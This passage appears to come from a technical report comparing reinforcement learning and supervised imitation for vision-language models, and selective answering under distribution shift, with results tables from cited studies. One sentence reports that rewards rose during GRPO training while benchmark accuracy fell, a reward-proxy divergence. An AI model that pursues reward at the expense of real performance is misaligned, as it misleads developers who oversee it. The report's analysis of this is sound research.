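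If six of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training moves the model towards the right ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, as happens with the easiest and hardest questions, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from GRPO. With imitation, the model learns from all the questions, and the hardest ones change the weights the most.

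Lu and colleagues had the model answer each training example eight times, sorted the examples by how many answers were right, and then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on each group. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on ImageNet photographs and tested it on both ordinary photographs and artistic versions of the same objects. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on only the hard examples raised its score on photographs by 7.1 points but lowered its score on the artistic versions by 14.1. Training it on medium examples raised its photograph score by about the same amount and its score on the artistic versions by 1.4 points.

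The main comparison used four unfamiliar test sets, two for naming objects and two for locating them from a description. The starting figures below are averages of the paper's scores for the model before this training.

| Training | 3-billion model (%) | 7-billion model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| Imitation, all examples | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 58.3 | 59.5 |
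| Imitation without the hard examples | 59.4 | 61.1 |

The paper reports the last figure as 62.1, but the four scores behind it average 61.1. Filtered imitation still did better than reinforcement learning, but by about 1.6 points rather than the 2.6 the paper reports. It was also three to five times as fast, including the time needed to sort the examples. Reinforcement learning kept a small lead on one of the two tests of locating objects.

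Reinforcement learning raised the average by about half a point over the starting score, and filtering by about two, so their advantage over ordinary imitation was mostly that they avoided the damage it did. The choice between these two methods can matter less than how much of the model the training changes. The experiments above used LoRA. When the team instead updated all the weights of the larger model, its score on the artistic images fell from 57.3% to 28.4% with ordinary imitation, and to about 47% with either reinforcement learning or filtered imitation.

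It is unclear why hard examples do harm. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the ImageNet label exactly, so a photograph could count as "hard" because its label was wrong or because the model answered with a reasonable synonym. Removing such photographs would help even if difficulty itself does no harm.

Filtering can also remove the examples a model needs. MedScope needed X-rays of collapsed lungs, but a model that has never learned to recognise the condition would get every one wrong, and the filter would remove them all. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because the model learns nothing from questions on which every attempt fails. Lu and colleagues' filter lowered scores on the familiar photographs by 2.3 to 2.5 points, which may be a mild form of this problem.

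Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a related pattern in mathematics questions with diagrams. They trained four Qwen models and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that skips questions where the answers are all right or all wrong.

| Model | Before training (%) | Imitation (%) | GRPO (%) | DAPO (%) | Imitation, then DAPO (%) |
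|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

Reinforcement learning had a clear advantage only with the strongest model. Yu and colleagues explain that weak models produce too few correct answers to reward, and that training by imitation first raises that number. Imitation before reinforcement learning helped in seven of their eight comparisons. However, the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that it can impair later reinforcement learning in vision-language models. The imitation data had an advantage because larger Qwen models had written the reasoning. These benchmarks measure skill at visual mathematics more than resistance to distribution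 shift.

Yu and colleagues also found that rewards kept rising during GRPO training while accuracy on one of the benchmarks fell, so a developer who tracked only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

Studies of language models likewise suggest that it is too simple to say reinforcement learning generalises and imitation memorises. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, report that imitation generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both had the same budget of generated answers, and better when the data also came from a careful mix of sources. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that Chu and colleagues trained for a relatively short time. However, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that as imitation training continues, reasoning outside the training data can first improve and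 then decline.

### Declining when an answer is likely to be wrong

If a failure can't be prevented, the system can still withhold the answer. In selective answering, the model gives each answer a confidence score and declines to answer when the score is below a threshold. A higher threshold lowers coverage, which is the share of inputs the model answers, but it should also lower the error rate among the remaining answers if wrong answers tend to have lower scores.

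Dong and colleagues measured this on HAC, again with small video-and-sound networks. When they set the threshold so that 95% of correct answers passed, an average of 73% of wrong answers also passed with plain training. Combining their rates with the accuracy of the same kind of network gives the error at each level of coverage.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error when answering everything (%) | Coverage with the threshold (%) | Error among the answers given (%) |
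|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, cartoons | Animals | 22.5 | 87 | 15 |
| Animals, cartoons | People | 24.1 | 90 | 20 |
| People, animals | Cartoons | 46.6 | 91 | 44 |

Selective answering helped least where the network made the most mistakes. On cartoons, declining to answer on almost a tenth of the clips lowered the error rate by less than three percentage points. Even these results are somewhat optimistic, because finding a threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers requires knowing which answers are correct. A hospital would have to set its threshold on familiar images, and that threshold might not suit new ones.

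The dedicated methods made little difference. The best of them let 67% of wrong answers through at the same setting. On HAC, CMRF was slightly more accurate than plain training, but its confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than those of plain training or any other dedicated method.

Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs before the model answers. The team mixed clips from HAC with clips from EPIC-Kitchens, whose actions the networks had not learned, and tested whether the networks' scores could tell them apart. The average AUROC was between 54.8% and 61.8%, where 50% is chance. When the HAC clips were cartoons and the training data had none, plain training and all eight dedicated methods scored below 50%. Their scores usually marked the kitchen clips as more familiar than the cartoons, even though the networks had been trained only on the actions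 shown in the cartoons.

The detectors were probably reacting to visual style more than to content. In an X-ray service, a detector with this weakness might reject a readable image because it came from a new scanner, yet fail to flag an image from the usual scanner that shows a disease missing from the training data.

Vision-language models can also express uncertainty in words. The tests on MMOOC showed that training can encourage this, though it somewhat reduced general accuracy. Because these models have much broader visual knowledge than the small networks, their scores might separate cartoons from kitchens better. An evaluator should still report their coverage and the error rate among answered questions separately for each kind of shift, because an average over the three rows of the table would hide the 44% error rate on cartoons.
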